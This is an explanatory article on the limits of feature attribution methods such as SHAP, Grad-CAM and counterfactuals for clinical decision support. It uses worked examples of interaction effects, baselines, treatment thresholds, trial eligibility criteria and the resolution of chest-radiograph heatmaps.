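# Limits of feature attribution for clinical decision support in multimodal medical AI

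## What the methods compute and what a clinical decision needs

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. It may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, mark a suspicious area on a scan or recommend a dose. Some of these systems use a multimodal model, which takes several kinds of data (modalities) at once, such as a chest radiograph with laboratory values and notes, or several MRI sequences of one brain. Clinicians already combine such data. *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging* (Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 87 per cent of radiologists said that clinical information significantly affects how they interpret an image.

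Such a model usually outputs only a number or label. To explain it, developers mostly use feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input's contribution to one output. They commonly use a different method for each modality. For the image, a method such as Grad-CAM produces a heatmap, which colours the regions that raised the output. For the record, SHAP produces a list of signed numbers, one for each laboratory value or diagnosis. One practical reason for using separate methods, as Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues note, is that maps designed for scans may not suit tables. They also describe an exception, HAIM, which converts images, tables, text and time series into numerical summaries and feeds them all to one classifier. Its developers trained more than 14,000 models, found that the multimodal ones outperformed single-source versions by 6 to 30 per cent, and computed Shapley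 values for every input.

Only 18.8 per cent of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* included any form of explanation, and most of those relied on Grad-CAM.

### SHAP, worked through for two findings

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this patient and its output at a baseline, the reference against which the method measures. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the contribution of input *i* as

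$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when it has only the inputs in *S*. The bracket on the right is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, so the sum is the average of that change over every ordering.

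Take a hypothetical model that estimates the risk of a bacterial infection from two yes/no findings: an opacity on the chest image, and a raised inflammatory marker in the blood. Its output is 0.05 with neither finding, 0.15 with either one alone and 0.65 with both. The patient has both, and the baseline is a patient with neither. If the image finding comes first, it lifts the risk from 0.05 to 0.15. If it comes second, it lifts the risk from 0.15 to 0.65. With two inputs each order has weight one half:

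$$\phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12(0.15-0.05)+\tfrac12(0.65-0.15)=0.05+0.25=0.30$$

The laboratory finding gets 0.30 by the same sum, and 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 gives back the output of 0.65.

One strength of these scores is that, together with a baseline value, they add up exactly to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent input have a score of zero, and that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs. They prove that, among explanations that add up one score per input, only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

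The image finding adds 0.10 to the risk on its own and 0.50 when the laboratory finding is already present, so its score of 0.30 is an average that matches neither effect. Each finding alone adds 0.10, but the two together add 0.60. Most of that increase, 0.40, comes from the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. SHAP divides this 0.40 equally between the two findings, and the scores do not show the division. A model with no interaction, in which each finding always adds 0.30, could therefore produce the same pair of scores.

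The scores also depend on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee start from the average output over a population, not from the output for a healthy patient. Suppose that half the patients on a ward have each finding, independently of the other. The average output there is 0.25. Knowing that one finding is present raises it to 0.40, and knowing that both are present raises it to 0.65, so each finding now gets ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.20. Only the comparison group has changed, not the patient or the model. Readers cannot interpret the score if the display omits the comparison group.

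Applying the method to a real record requires two approximations. First, most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values drawn from other patients and averages the results, commonly assuming that the inputs are independent. Laboratory values are not independent, so the procedure may query the model about a combination that no patient has, such as a haemoglobin of 50 g/L with a normal haematocrit. Second, two findings require four model outputs, but thirty would require over a billion, so Lundberg and Lee estimate the scores by weighted regression on a sample of combinations.

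### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. They used the maps from the last convolutional layer, reasoning that these respond to meaningful parts of an object and still preserve the position of those parts.

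The calculation begins with the network's raw score for one class *c*, say pneumonia, before its conversion into a probability. Call this score *yᶜ*, and call the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j* *A* with those indices. The software computes the gradient, that is, how much *yᶜ* would rise for a small increase in each cell, and averages it over all *Z* cells of the map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

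This gives one weight per map. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets every negative result to zero, the operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Bigr)$$

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.25, a cell where they hold 2 and 1 comes to 0.75 and keeps its colour. A cell where they hold 0.5 and 3 comes to −0.50, which the ReLU sets to zero. The second cell counted against pneumonia, but on the finished heatmap it looks the same as a cell that had no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values deliberately, because they wanted to show only what supports the class and found that heatmaps without the ReLU located objects less well. This is a considerable omission for a radiologist, who reasons from the absence of signs as well as their presence.

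The heatmap is also coarse. In the networks used, its grid measured 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A small nodule and the vessel next to it can fall into the same block.

Grad-CAM still has advantages. It needs no retraining and only one forward and one partial backward pass. On a standard set of photographs, its error rate in locating the labelled object was 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 and 70.9 per cent for two earlier techniques on the same network. Selvaraju and colleagues also report that a sharpened version of the maps helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks when both had made the same prediction.

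The heatmap and the list of SHAP values have no common unit, because SHAP values add up to a difference in the output and the cells of a Grad-CAM map do not. A clinician who sees a bright patch on the scan and a tall bar beside C-reactive protein cannot tell from them whether the scan or the blood test contributed more to the prediction. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) therefore calls for a separate modality attribution, a figure for how much each data source contributed to the prediction, before anyone looks at single features.

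### Counterfactuals as a search for the nearest different answer

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output. The idea suits medicine well. MYCIN, an early rule-based program for identifying bacteria, contained the rule that a gram-negative coccus is probably *Neisseria*. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) uses it to show how a rule of that sort turns into a counterfactual: with a different stain or a different shape, the program would not have been confident of *Neisseria*. For a trained model *f*, an original input *x* and a desired output *y′*, the same work writes the search as

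$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term penalises a candidate *x′* whose output misses the target, and *d* penalises its distance from the real patient. Only the input changes; the model stays fixed. In practice, the software solves for *x′*, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Starting the search from several random points gives several counterfactuals for the same case.

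Nearly everything depends on the distance. The recommended default is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a patient's value from the median. If lactate typically varies by 0.5 mmol/L and the platelet count by 60, then a change of 1 mmol/L in lactate costs 2 and a change of 60 in platelets costs 1. This puts variables with different units on one scale, and the sum of absolute differences favours answers that alter few of them. It does not make the answer possible. In a test on law-school admissions data with a cruder distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for a variable that could only be 0 or 1. With images the difficulty is worse, because the same mathematics produces adversarial perturbations, changes too slight for a person to notice that flip the label.

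For the infection patient, a search for a risk of 0.15 has two equally near solutions, removing the opacity or removing the raised marker. A clinician who sees only the first might conclude that the blood test did not matter. In discussing race, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns that a counterfactual that leaves a variable unchanged does not show that the variable was irrelevant, although one that changes it does show that the decision depended on it.

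### The probability at which treatment pays

None of this yet touches the decision. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out when to treat a patient whose diagnosis remains uncertain after all suitable tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let *p* be the probability of disease, and let utility be a number for how good an outcome is. There are four outcomes: treated with the disease (*U*₁), treated without it (*U*₂), untreated with it (*U*₃) and untreated without it (*U*₄). The expected utilities are

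$$EU_{\text{treat}}=pU_1+(1-p)U_2,\qquad EU_{\text{wait}}=pU_3+(1-p)U_4$$

The benefit of treatment is what a diseased patient gains from it, *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃. The harm is what a patient without the disease loses by it, *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂. The two choices are equally good when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, which gives the decision threshold

$$p_t=\frac{H}{H+B}=\frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

A patient should be treated if their probability of infection is above the threshold. If the benefit of treatment is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. The patient with both findings, at 0.65, should therefore get the antibiotic, and a patient with one finding, at 0.15, should not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, as it might be for a frail patient who would tolerate an untreated infection badly, the threshold drops to 0.10. The patient at 0.15 should then get the antibiotic, even though the model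 and all its attributions are the same.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the scheme to cases where a further test is available. It uses one threshold between withholding treatment and testing, and another between testing and treating without testing.

Djulbegovic and colleagues restrict the classic formula to cases where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. The formula fails when the event to be prevented also defines the disease, as with a recurrent clot in the veins, because it counts the event twice. For such patients, they compare the untreated risk of the event with the treatment's harm divided by its relative risk reduction. If a blood thinner seriously harms 2 per cent of patients and prevents 80 per cent of recurrences, treatment is worthwhile above a recurrence risk of 2.5 per cent. The threshold rises to 5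 per cent for a patient who dreads bleeding twice as much as a clot, a preference that appears in neither the scan nor the laboratory record.

### Four questions about one score

A clinician looking at the 0.65 may want to know any of four things, and the methods described so far answer two of them.

| Question | Answer for the infection patient | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved the score? | Each finding +0.30, from a baseline of 0.05 | SHAP; Grad-CAM for regions of the image |
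| How would the score change if an input changed? | To 0.15 without either one of the findings | A counterfactual, or simply rerunning the model |
| Is the score right for this patient? | The model alone cannot settle it | Validation data, and facts about the patient outside the model |
| What would an action do to the patient? | The model alone cannot settle it | Trials, or a causal model |

Applying a treatment threshold requires a calibrated probability and estimates of the benefit and harm of treatment. The formula does not include attribution scores.

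Whether a score is right depends partly on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Suppose 25 of every 100 patients who score 0.15 turn out to be infected, and the treatment threshold is 0.20. All of these patients should be treated, but the software advises against it. The SHAP values still add up exactly, because they account for the model's output rather than the infection. Bakumenko and colleagues treat calibration and uncertainty as engineering requirements separate from attribution. They also cite interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, which suggests that doctors want more from an explanation than a ranking of inputs. Even a well-calibrated score of 0.15 is a frequency in a group. If a particular patient is taking a drug that suppresses the immune system and the model has no input for it, the clinician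 has reason to set the score aside.

Counterfactuals do not predict the effect of an action, although their wording can make them sound like advice. "With a normal marker the risk would have been 0.15" describes how the model's score depends on the marker. A drug that returned the marker to normal without affecting the bacteria would lower the score to 0.15 but leave the patient just as ill. Predicting the effect of treatment requires a causal model, which describes which variables affect which. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explainability in clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may infer causes from explanations based on correlation.

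### Faithful, plausible, or both

An explanation can be wrong even about what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often conflate the two. In medicine, plausibility largely means how well the explanation agrees with what an expert expects.

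A pneumonia model might rely on a label printed by the portable scanner, which staff use for the sickest patients. The label is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A heatmap that highlights the label is faithful, because it shows what the model used, but implausible as a medical reason for the diagnosis. It is very useful because it exposes the shortcut. If the heatmap highlights the lower lung instead, it is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the worst case when someone acts on the belief that it shows the model's reasoning.

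Expert approval therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, and neither can better performance by users. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would perform better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation might similarly help a clinician, and faithfulness does not guarantee that an explanation will help.

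Tests of faithfulness therefore work on the model itself. A common test deletes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes. In the infection model, deleting either finding lowers the risk by 0.50, although each has an attribution of only 0.30. For a patient who has only the opacity, SHAP with the same baseline gives it 0.10, which is exactly how much deleting it lowers the risk. So the same method on the same model can match the effect of deletion for some patients but not others. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness by task and by region of the input, since almost any method would fail an all-or-nothing standard somewhere. They also note that heatmaps assume the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false when the parts interact.

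Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, brought the distinction into radiology after a study with 30 neurosurgeons. They found that physicians use an explanation's plausibility to judge the AI's suggestion, leaning towards the suggestion if the highlighted region makes sense and against it if not. This works only if explanations look reasonable when the model is right and odd when it is wrong, a property they call informative plausibility. They make faithfulness a precondition because without it a doctor may reject correct advice because the explanation method performed badly, or accept wrong advice because somebody chose the method for its convincing pictures.

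### Explanation or validation

Clinicians ask for explanations. In interviews that Bakumenko and colleagues cite, one intensive-care doctor "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". Jin and colleagues collect mostly practical reasons for wanting explanations, such as checking a prediction, resolving a disagreement with the software and noticing bias.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that existing methods are unlikely to explain a model's output adequately for individual patients, and that thorough internal and external validation is the more direct route to safe systems. In the same year, *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautioned regulators against requiring explanations of black-box models, because such a rule would currently yield only after-the-fact approximations.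 On this view, medicine already relies on trials to show that some drugs work, even though nobody knows their mechanism.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, arguing that validation should be the default and that the need for explanation is a separate question for each application. They compare clinical AI with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because the machines have failure modes that a user must know how to control. They also argue that the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. Highlighting a kidney does not show whether the model responded to the kidney, because pixels have no meaning of their own. But a doctor can interpret a glucose value, and seeing that the model gave no weight to a worrying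 one is a reason to distrust the prediction.

This last argument is good, but it establishes less than it may seem to, because even when the glucose value is clear, the score attached to it still depends on the baseline and hides interactions. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations are generally not evidence of causal effects. Their position has also softened. The preprint, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", while the journal version calls it "a useful tool".

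The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. By Cinà and colleagues' account, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help in studying a model's general behaviour, and nobody in the exchange proposes skipping validation. They still disagree about the use of explanations for individual patients. In that setting, an explanation can help only indirectly, by giving the clinician a reason to believe that the patient's true probability is higher or lower than the score. Whether explanations do this has to be tested. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies of working systems in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, and they still write that the value of these methods has to be proven in practice.

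## Shapley values in the design of cancer trials

In 2021, researchers from Stanford University and the drug company Genentech used Shapley values to judge which patients trials for advanced non-small cell lung cancer need to exclude (Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, *Nature*). Trials exclude patients through eligibility criteria, such as a minimum platelet count or a limit on earlier treatment. Eight in ten patients with this cancer do not qualify for drug trials, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021). James Zou, who co-led the work, explained in The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021) that strict laboratory thresholds unintentionally exclude many women and older patients.

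The team's software, Trial Pathfinder, imitates a trial using routine records, here from 61,094 patients at 280 US clinics. It selects patients who meet chosen criteria, compares those who received the new drug with those who received the alternative, and computes the hazard ratio for death. This ratio is the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the alternative, so a value below 1 favours the new drug.

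The Shapley formula then applies as before, with the eligibility criteria as the inputs and *v(S)* as the hazard ratio among patients who meet all the criteria in *S*. A criterion's value is the average change in the hazard ratio when the software adds that criterion to the possible sets of the others. A negative value means that, on average, the drug looks better when the criterion applies. Unlike most clinical models, a trial can run without one of its inputs, so the software doesn't have to substitute a value for the missing one.

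Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote this sentence as an example of a reading that can mislead. Some invented hazard ratios for a trial with two criteria show how:

| How the two criteria behave | Ratio with neither | With either one alone | With both | Shapley value of each | Ratio if the full trial drops one |
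|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| They cancel out | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 |
| They overlap | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.70 |

When the criteria cancel out, each has a Shapley value of zero, yet dropping one changes the hazard ratio by 0.10. When criteria overlap, such as two liver tests that exclude the same patients, the values overstate the effect of dropping one. Each test has a value of −0.05, but the trial could drop either with no effect as long as it kept the other.

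There was probably little cancellation in the lung-cancer data. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a simulation of many combinations of criteria in this cancer, which found little variation in the hazard ratio. If the ratio hardly changes whichever criteria apply, a value near zero means roughly what Liu and colleagues took it to mean. But that reading depends on the small variation, which can't be seen from the Shapley value alone.

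Liu and colleagues also tested their proposal directly by computing the hazard ratio among the patients whom the relaxed criteria would admit. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that the number of eligible patients doubled and the ratio fell by 0.05. They also found that about the same share of patients withdrew because of side effects whether a trial's criteria were strict or lenient. This safety result is weaker than the hazard ratio result, because a comparison between whole trials cannot show that any particular criterion can be dropped.

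### The method in myeloma and lung disease

Later attempts to use Trial Pathfinder had problems mainly with the records. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a study funded by Sanofi, applied it to nine completed trials in relapsed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The researchers used two databases and recalculated every value on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to get a confidence interval for each. The two databases sometimes led to different decisions about the same criterion in the same trial.

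Worse, the imitated trials often failed to reproduce the results of the real ones. Only three of the nine gave concordant results in one database, and one in the other. In the CASTOR trial, the real hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.39, a large benefit. The imitation, with all the criteria that the records could support, gave 1.08, which is no benefit. Shapley values that divide up the 1.08 therefore provide very little information about which criteria affected the 0.39, even if their confidence intervals are narrow.

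In *Data-driven trial design*, a Pfizer study, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) extended the method to dupilumab, an antibody for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Their outcome was the ratio of flare-up rates, and they too read Shapley values near zero as no significant effect. For COPD, the values led them to keep nine of the 29 criteria they could imitate, which raised the number of patients from 4,333 to 118,739. They report that the estimates changed by less than 10 per cent, but their results table shows a larger change. The COPD ratio was 0.77 in the original trial, 0.51 in the imitation with all 29 criteria and 0.35 with the nine. The interval around 0.51 runs from 0.24 to 0.79, so the drop from 0.51 to 0.35 could be due to chance. Still, the 20 discarded criteria may have an effect together even though the method marked each of them as dispensable.

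### Why one score fits opposite models

The objection that Bilodeau and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2024 applies beyond trials, to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output over the baseline population. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the patient, have these properties.

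Suppose a model predicts the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from serum potassium. Both low and high potassium are dangerous, so the risk curve is U-shaped. The predicted risk is 22 per cent at 2.8 mmol/L, 2 per cent at 4.2, 6 per cent at 5.5, 12 per cent at 6.0 and 22 per cent at 6.5. Of every ten patients in the comparison population, eight have a potassium of 4.2, one has 2.8 and one has 6.5, so their average predicted risk is (8 × 2 + 22 + 22)/10 = 6 per cent.

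A patient with a potassium of 5.5 mmol/L has a risk of 6 per cent, exactly the average, so completeness forces potassium's attribution to be zero. Adding separate terms for age or kidney function would not change this, because attributions are linear. A doctor who reads the zero as "potassium does not matter here" is wrong, since a rise of 0.5 mmol/L would double the risk.

If the curve changes only far from the patient, so that the risk at 2.8 and at 6.5 becomes 42 per cent, the average rises to 10 per cent and the attribution falls to −4 percentage points, although nothing has changed for patients with potassium near 5.5. Changing the distant parts of the curve can give the patient any score. A second curve could therefore fall at 5.5 instead of rising and, with its far ends adjusted, still give the patient the same score as the first. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example by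 proving that such pairs exist for every patient and every possible score, provided that the family of models includes curves made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, and that some of the baseline population lies outside the neighbourhood around the patient.

They put the consequence in terms that doctors know from diagnostic tests. The user must decide from the score whether the model behaves in one way near the patient or in another, for example whether it ignores an input or responds to it. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a model that responds, and specificity the probability of recognising one that does not, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. Then, for every rule the user might apply to the score,

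$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Calling 70 per cent of models responsive at random, without using the score, also gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to Liu's study, but this application is doubtful. Their proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, and they expect it to extend only to discrete inputs with more than a few values. An eligibility criterion that is either on or off has only two values. The cancelling criteria are a better argument against the near-zero reading here, and that argument does not depend on the theorem.

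### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether a result about the least favourable model matters for the models that people train. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three datasets of small images. None of the datasets was medical. For each one, they retrained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, in 20 steps, and recorded how the output changed.

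This gave them the correct answers to two questions, and they scored each method against those answers. The recourse task was to tell whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, which is what a rejected loan applicant needs to know. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output depended noticeably on an input at all, as one would ask about a watermark on a radiograph.

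SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the example; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to such copies. They also failed in many cases, and nothing indicated in advance when they would. Every method was close to random guessing on images, but this is weaker evidence against using them in radiology because the tests treated single pixels as the inputs, and radiologists look at regions.

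The experiments also use SHAP to assess small changes around one example, whereas SHAP compares the example with a population. Its failure is therefore unsurprising, but people do use the scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite applications in intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis, and two studies that used attributions to decide which inputs to adjust for fairness.

Their remedy is to ask the model directly. To learn how it responds to potassium, one enters 6.0 and 6.5, leaves everything else alone and reads off 12 and 22 per cent. They also work out how many such queries are enough. Let δ be the range of changes of interest, ε the smallest change in output worth detecting, and *L* the fastest rate at which the output can change. With *n* randomly placed queries, a test that reports a dependence only when it sees one has perfect specificity and

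$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For *L* = 1, a range of 5 per cent and a change in output of 1 per cent, five queries give a sensitivity of 0.92. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark require roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90 per cent. That is still feasible for a developer, and the calculation for one laboratory value is trivial. The equivalent in Liu's setting is to drop one or more criteria and recompute the hazard ratio.

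### Simple models, and how to read a SHAP plot

A hospital only has to worry about the model it uses, which may be simple. Bilodeau and colleagues partly accept this argument, because all the methods they tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. They also suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because the networks there had learned something close to a simple function. But simplicity alone is not enough, because they also prove a result for very simple single-input curves of the form *axⁿ* − *x*. When *a* varies at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

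*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an additive model, which sums separate functions of each input, an input's SHAP value depends on that input alone. A dependence plot, which shows the SHAP values of many patients against the input, then traces exactly how the prediction changes with the input. The potassium model is additive, so its plot would show the whole U-shaped curve, including the steep rise after 5.5, even though the patient's own score is zero. A bar chart beside a patient's record displays only the individual score, which doesn't reveal the curve even when the model is additive.

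Günther and colleagues describe three mistakes that a doctor could make with a heart-disease model when the patient is 43 and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values. Across the whole dataset they mostly do, at about −0.3 to −0.1 around that age, but for another model the 50 patients most like the one in question had both positive and negative values. The doctor may also see that a 53-year-old has a value of zero and infer that the 43-year-old's predicted risk would be higher at 53. Or the doctor may see the values rise with age across the plot and infer that predicted risk always rises with age.

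The last two inferences can fail even when the plot looks orderly. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise, yet the patient's predicted risk falls when only age increases. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain on exertion, and the age plot omits those changes. They propose an explanation card on which the developer states what a reader may conclude. For SHAP, the software takes the 50 nearest patients, varies the age of each, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes as a band around the plot. Doctors should use the plot as a guide to the prediction for patients of this kind only if the band is narrow. Because the band comes from rerunning the model, this in effect adds the remedy of Bilodeau and colleagues to a SHAP display.

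### Two inputs with the same information

When clinical inputs are correlated, as they often are, there is more than one Shapley value to choose from. Suppose a record contains two creatinine results, one from the central laboratory and one from a bedside analyser, which always agree. Half of all patients have a high result (1) and half have a normal one (0). The model outputs the laboratory result and does not use the bedside one. For a patient whose results are both high, the output is 1, compared with an average output of 0.5.

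Interventional Shapley values fill in a missing input without regard to the known ones. If the software knows only the bedside result, it draws the laboratory result from the whole population and the expected output stays at 0.5. The bedside result therefore gets no credit:

$$\phi_{\text{lab}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{bedside}}=0$$

Conditional Shapley values use what the known inputs imply about the missing one. A high bedside result implies a high laboratory result, so the expected output rises to 1 as soon as either is known:

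$$\phi_{\text{lab}}=\phi_{\text{bedside}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Half the credit has gone to an input that the model ignores. The correlation need not be perfect for that input to receive credit. If the two results agree in 90 per cent of patients, the bedside analyser still gets 0.20. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) uses an example of the same form to argue that conditional values can mislead.

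*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that both the conditional and the interventional versions of Shapley values have drawbacks. The conditional version requires an additional model of how the inputs depend on one another. The interventional version tests the model on impossible combinations of inputs, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit values that cannot occur together, and the model's outputs there may be arbitrary. Giving credit to an unused input is not always a fault. If a model never sees a patient's ethnicity but uses the postcode as a proxy for it, conditional values can reveal the connection.

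Researchers disagree about whether interventional or conditional Shapley values should be the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend interventional values for almost all uses, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management because interventional ones rely on impossible combinations of inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the question. For loan applicants, who want to know why a model gave its answer, the paper found that interventional values were the better guide to changing the prediction. For gene-expression data, where the aim was to find the genes at work, conditional values identified more of the true genes when the model was sparse, meaning that it used only a few of the many inputs. A sparse model tends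 to pick one of several correlated genes, and conditional values share the credit among them. Chen and colleagues obtained some of the same effect with interventional values by training a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes.

A clinician who wants to know whether the software used a laboratory result needs the interventional value. The intervention is on the model's input, though the name can suggest otherwise. Günther and colleagues list another common misreading, the belief that these values reveal causes in the real world.

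### Eight definitions and 3,735 decisions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of Shapley definition matters to the people who read the scores. It compared eight definitions, including a conditional one and several with different baselines, changing only the scores and keeping the display identical. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases shown in random order, some with no explanation. Most of the data were financial, but one of the five datasets concerned maternal health.

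No definition of the Shapley value improved the accuracy of decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those with no explanation, and none of these differences was reliable. Some definitions did raise confidence. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with conditional values, 1.55 with a counterfactual version and 1.49 with the population mean as the baseline, while some other definitions hardly changed confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Their main results do not quite establish this, because participants could have become more confident without following the model more often. Higher confidence without better accuracy is still a problem if confident people check less.

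They also tested whether the usual technical measures of a good explanation, such as deletion tests and sparsity (how concentrated the scores are on a few inputs), predict how people respond to it. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The definition with a baseline of zero did best on the deletion test, but participants rated it the least clear of the eight.

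## Heatmaps on chest radiographs

The single-pixel tests by Bilodeau and colleagues don't show how well heatmaps work on chest radiographs, because Grad-CAM marks whole regions of these images, such as the base of a lung or the border of the heart.

### What one cell of the map covers

Many networks for chest radiographs take an image of 224 by 224 pixels and reduce it, layer by layer, to a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM computes one value for each cell. If the image shows an area 35 cm wide, each cell is

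$$\frac{35\ \text{cm}}{7}=5\ \text{cm}$$

wide and covers 25 cm². A nodule 2 cm across has an area of about 3 cm², one eighth of the cell. A cell at the top of the lung can contain part of the collarbone, several ribs, the tip of the lung and the letter that a radiographer places on the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

The finished heatmap looks much finer than the grid behind it because the software stretches the grid to the size of the radiograph and blends neighbouring colours. *ai-corona*, a system for diagnosing COVID-19 from CT scans, stretches a 10 by 10 map to 512 by 512 pixels, so each value spreads over a block about 51 pixels wide. The smooth outline comes from this stretching and does not follow an anatomical border. Each layer of filters also combines neighbouring cells from the layer before, so a cell in the last layer may depend on a large part of the image,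 not only the pixels beneath it.

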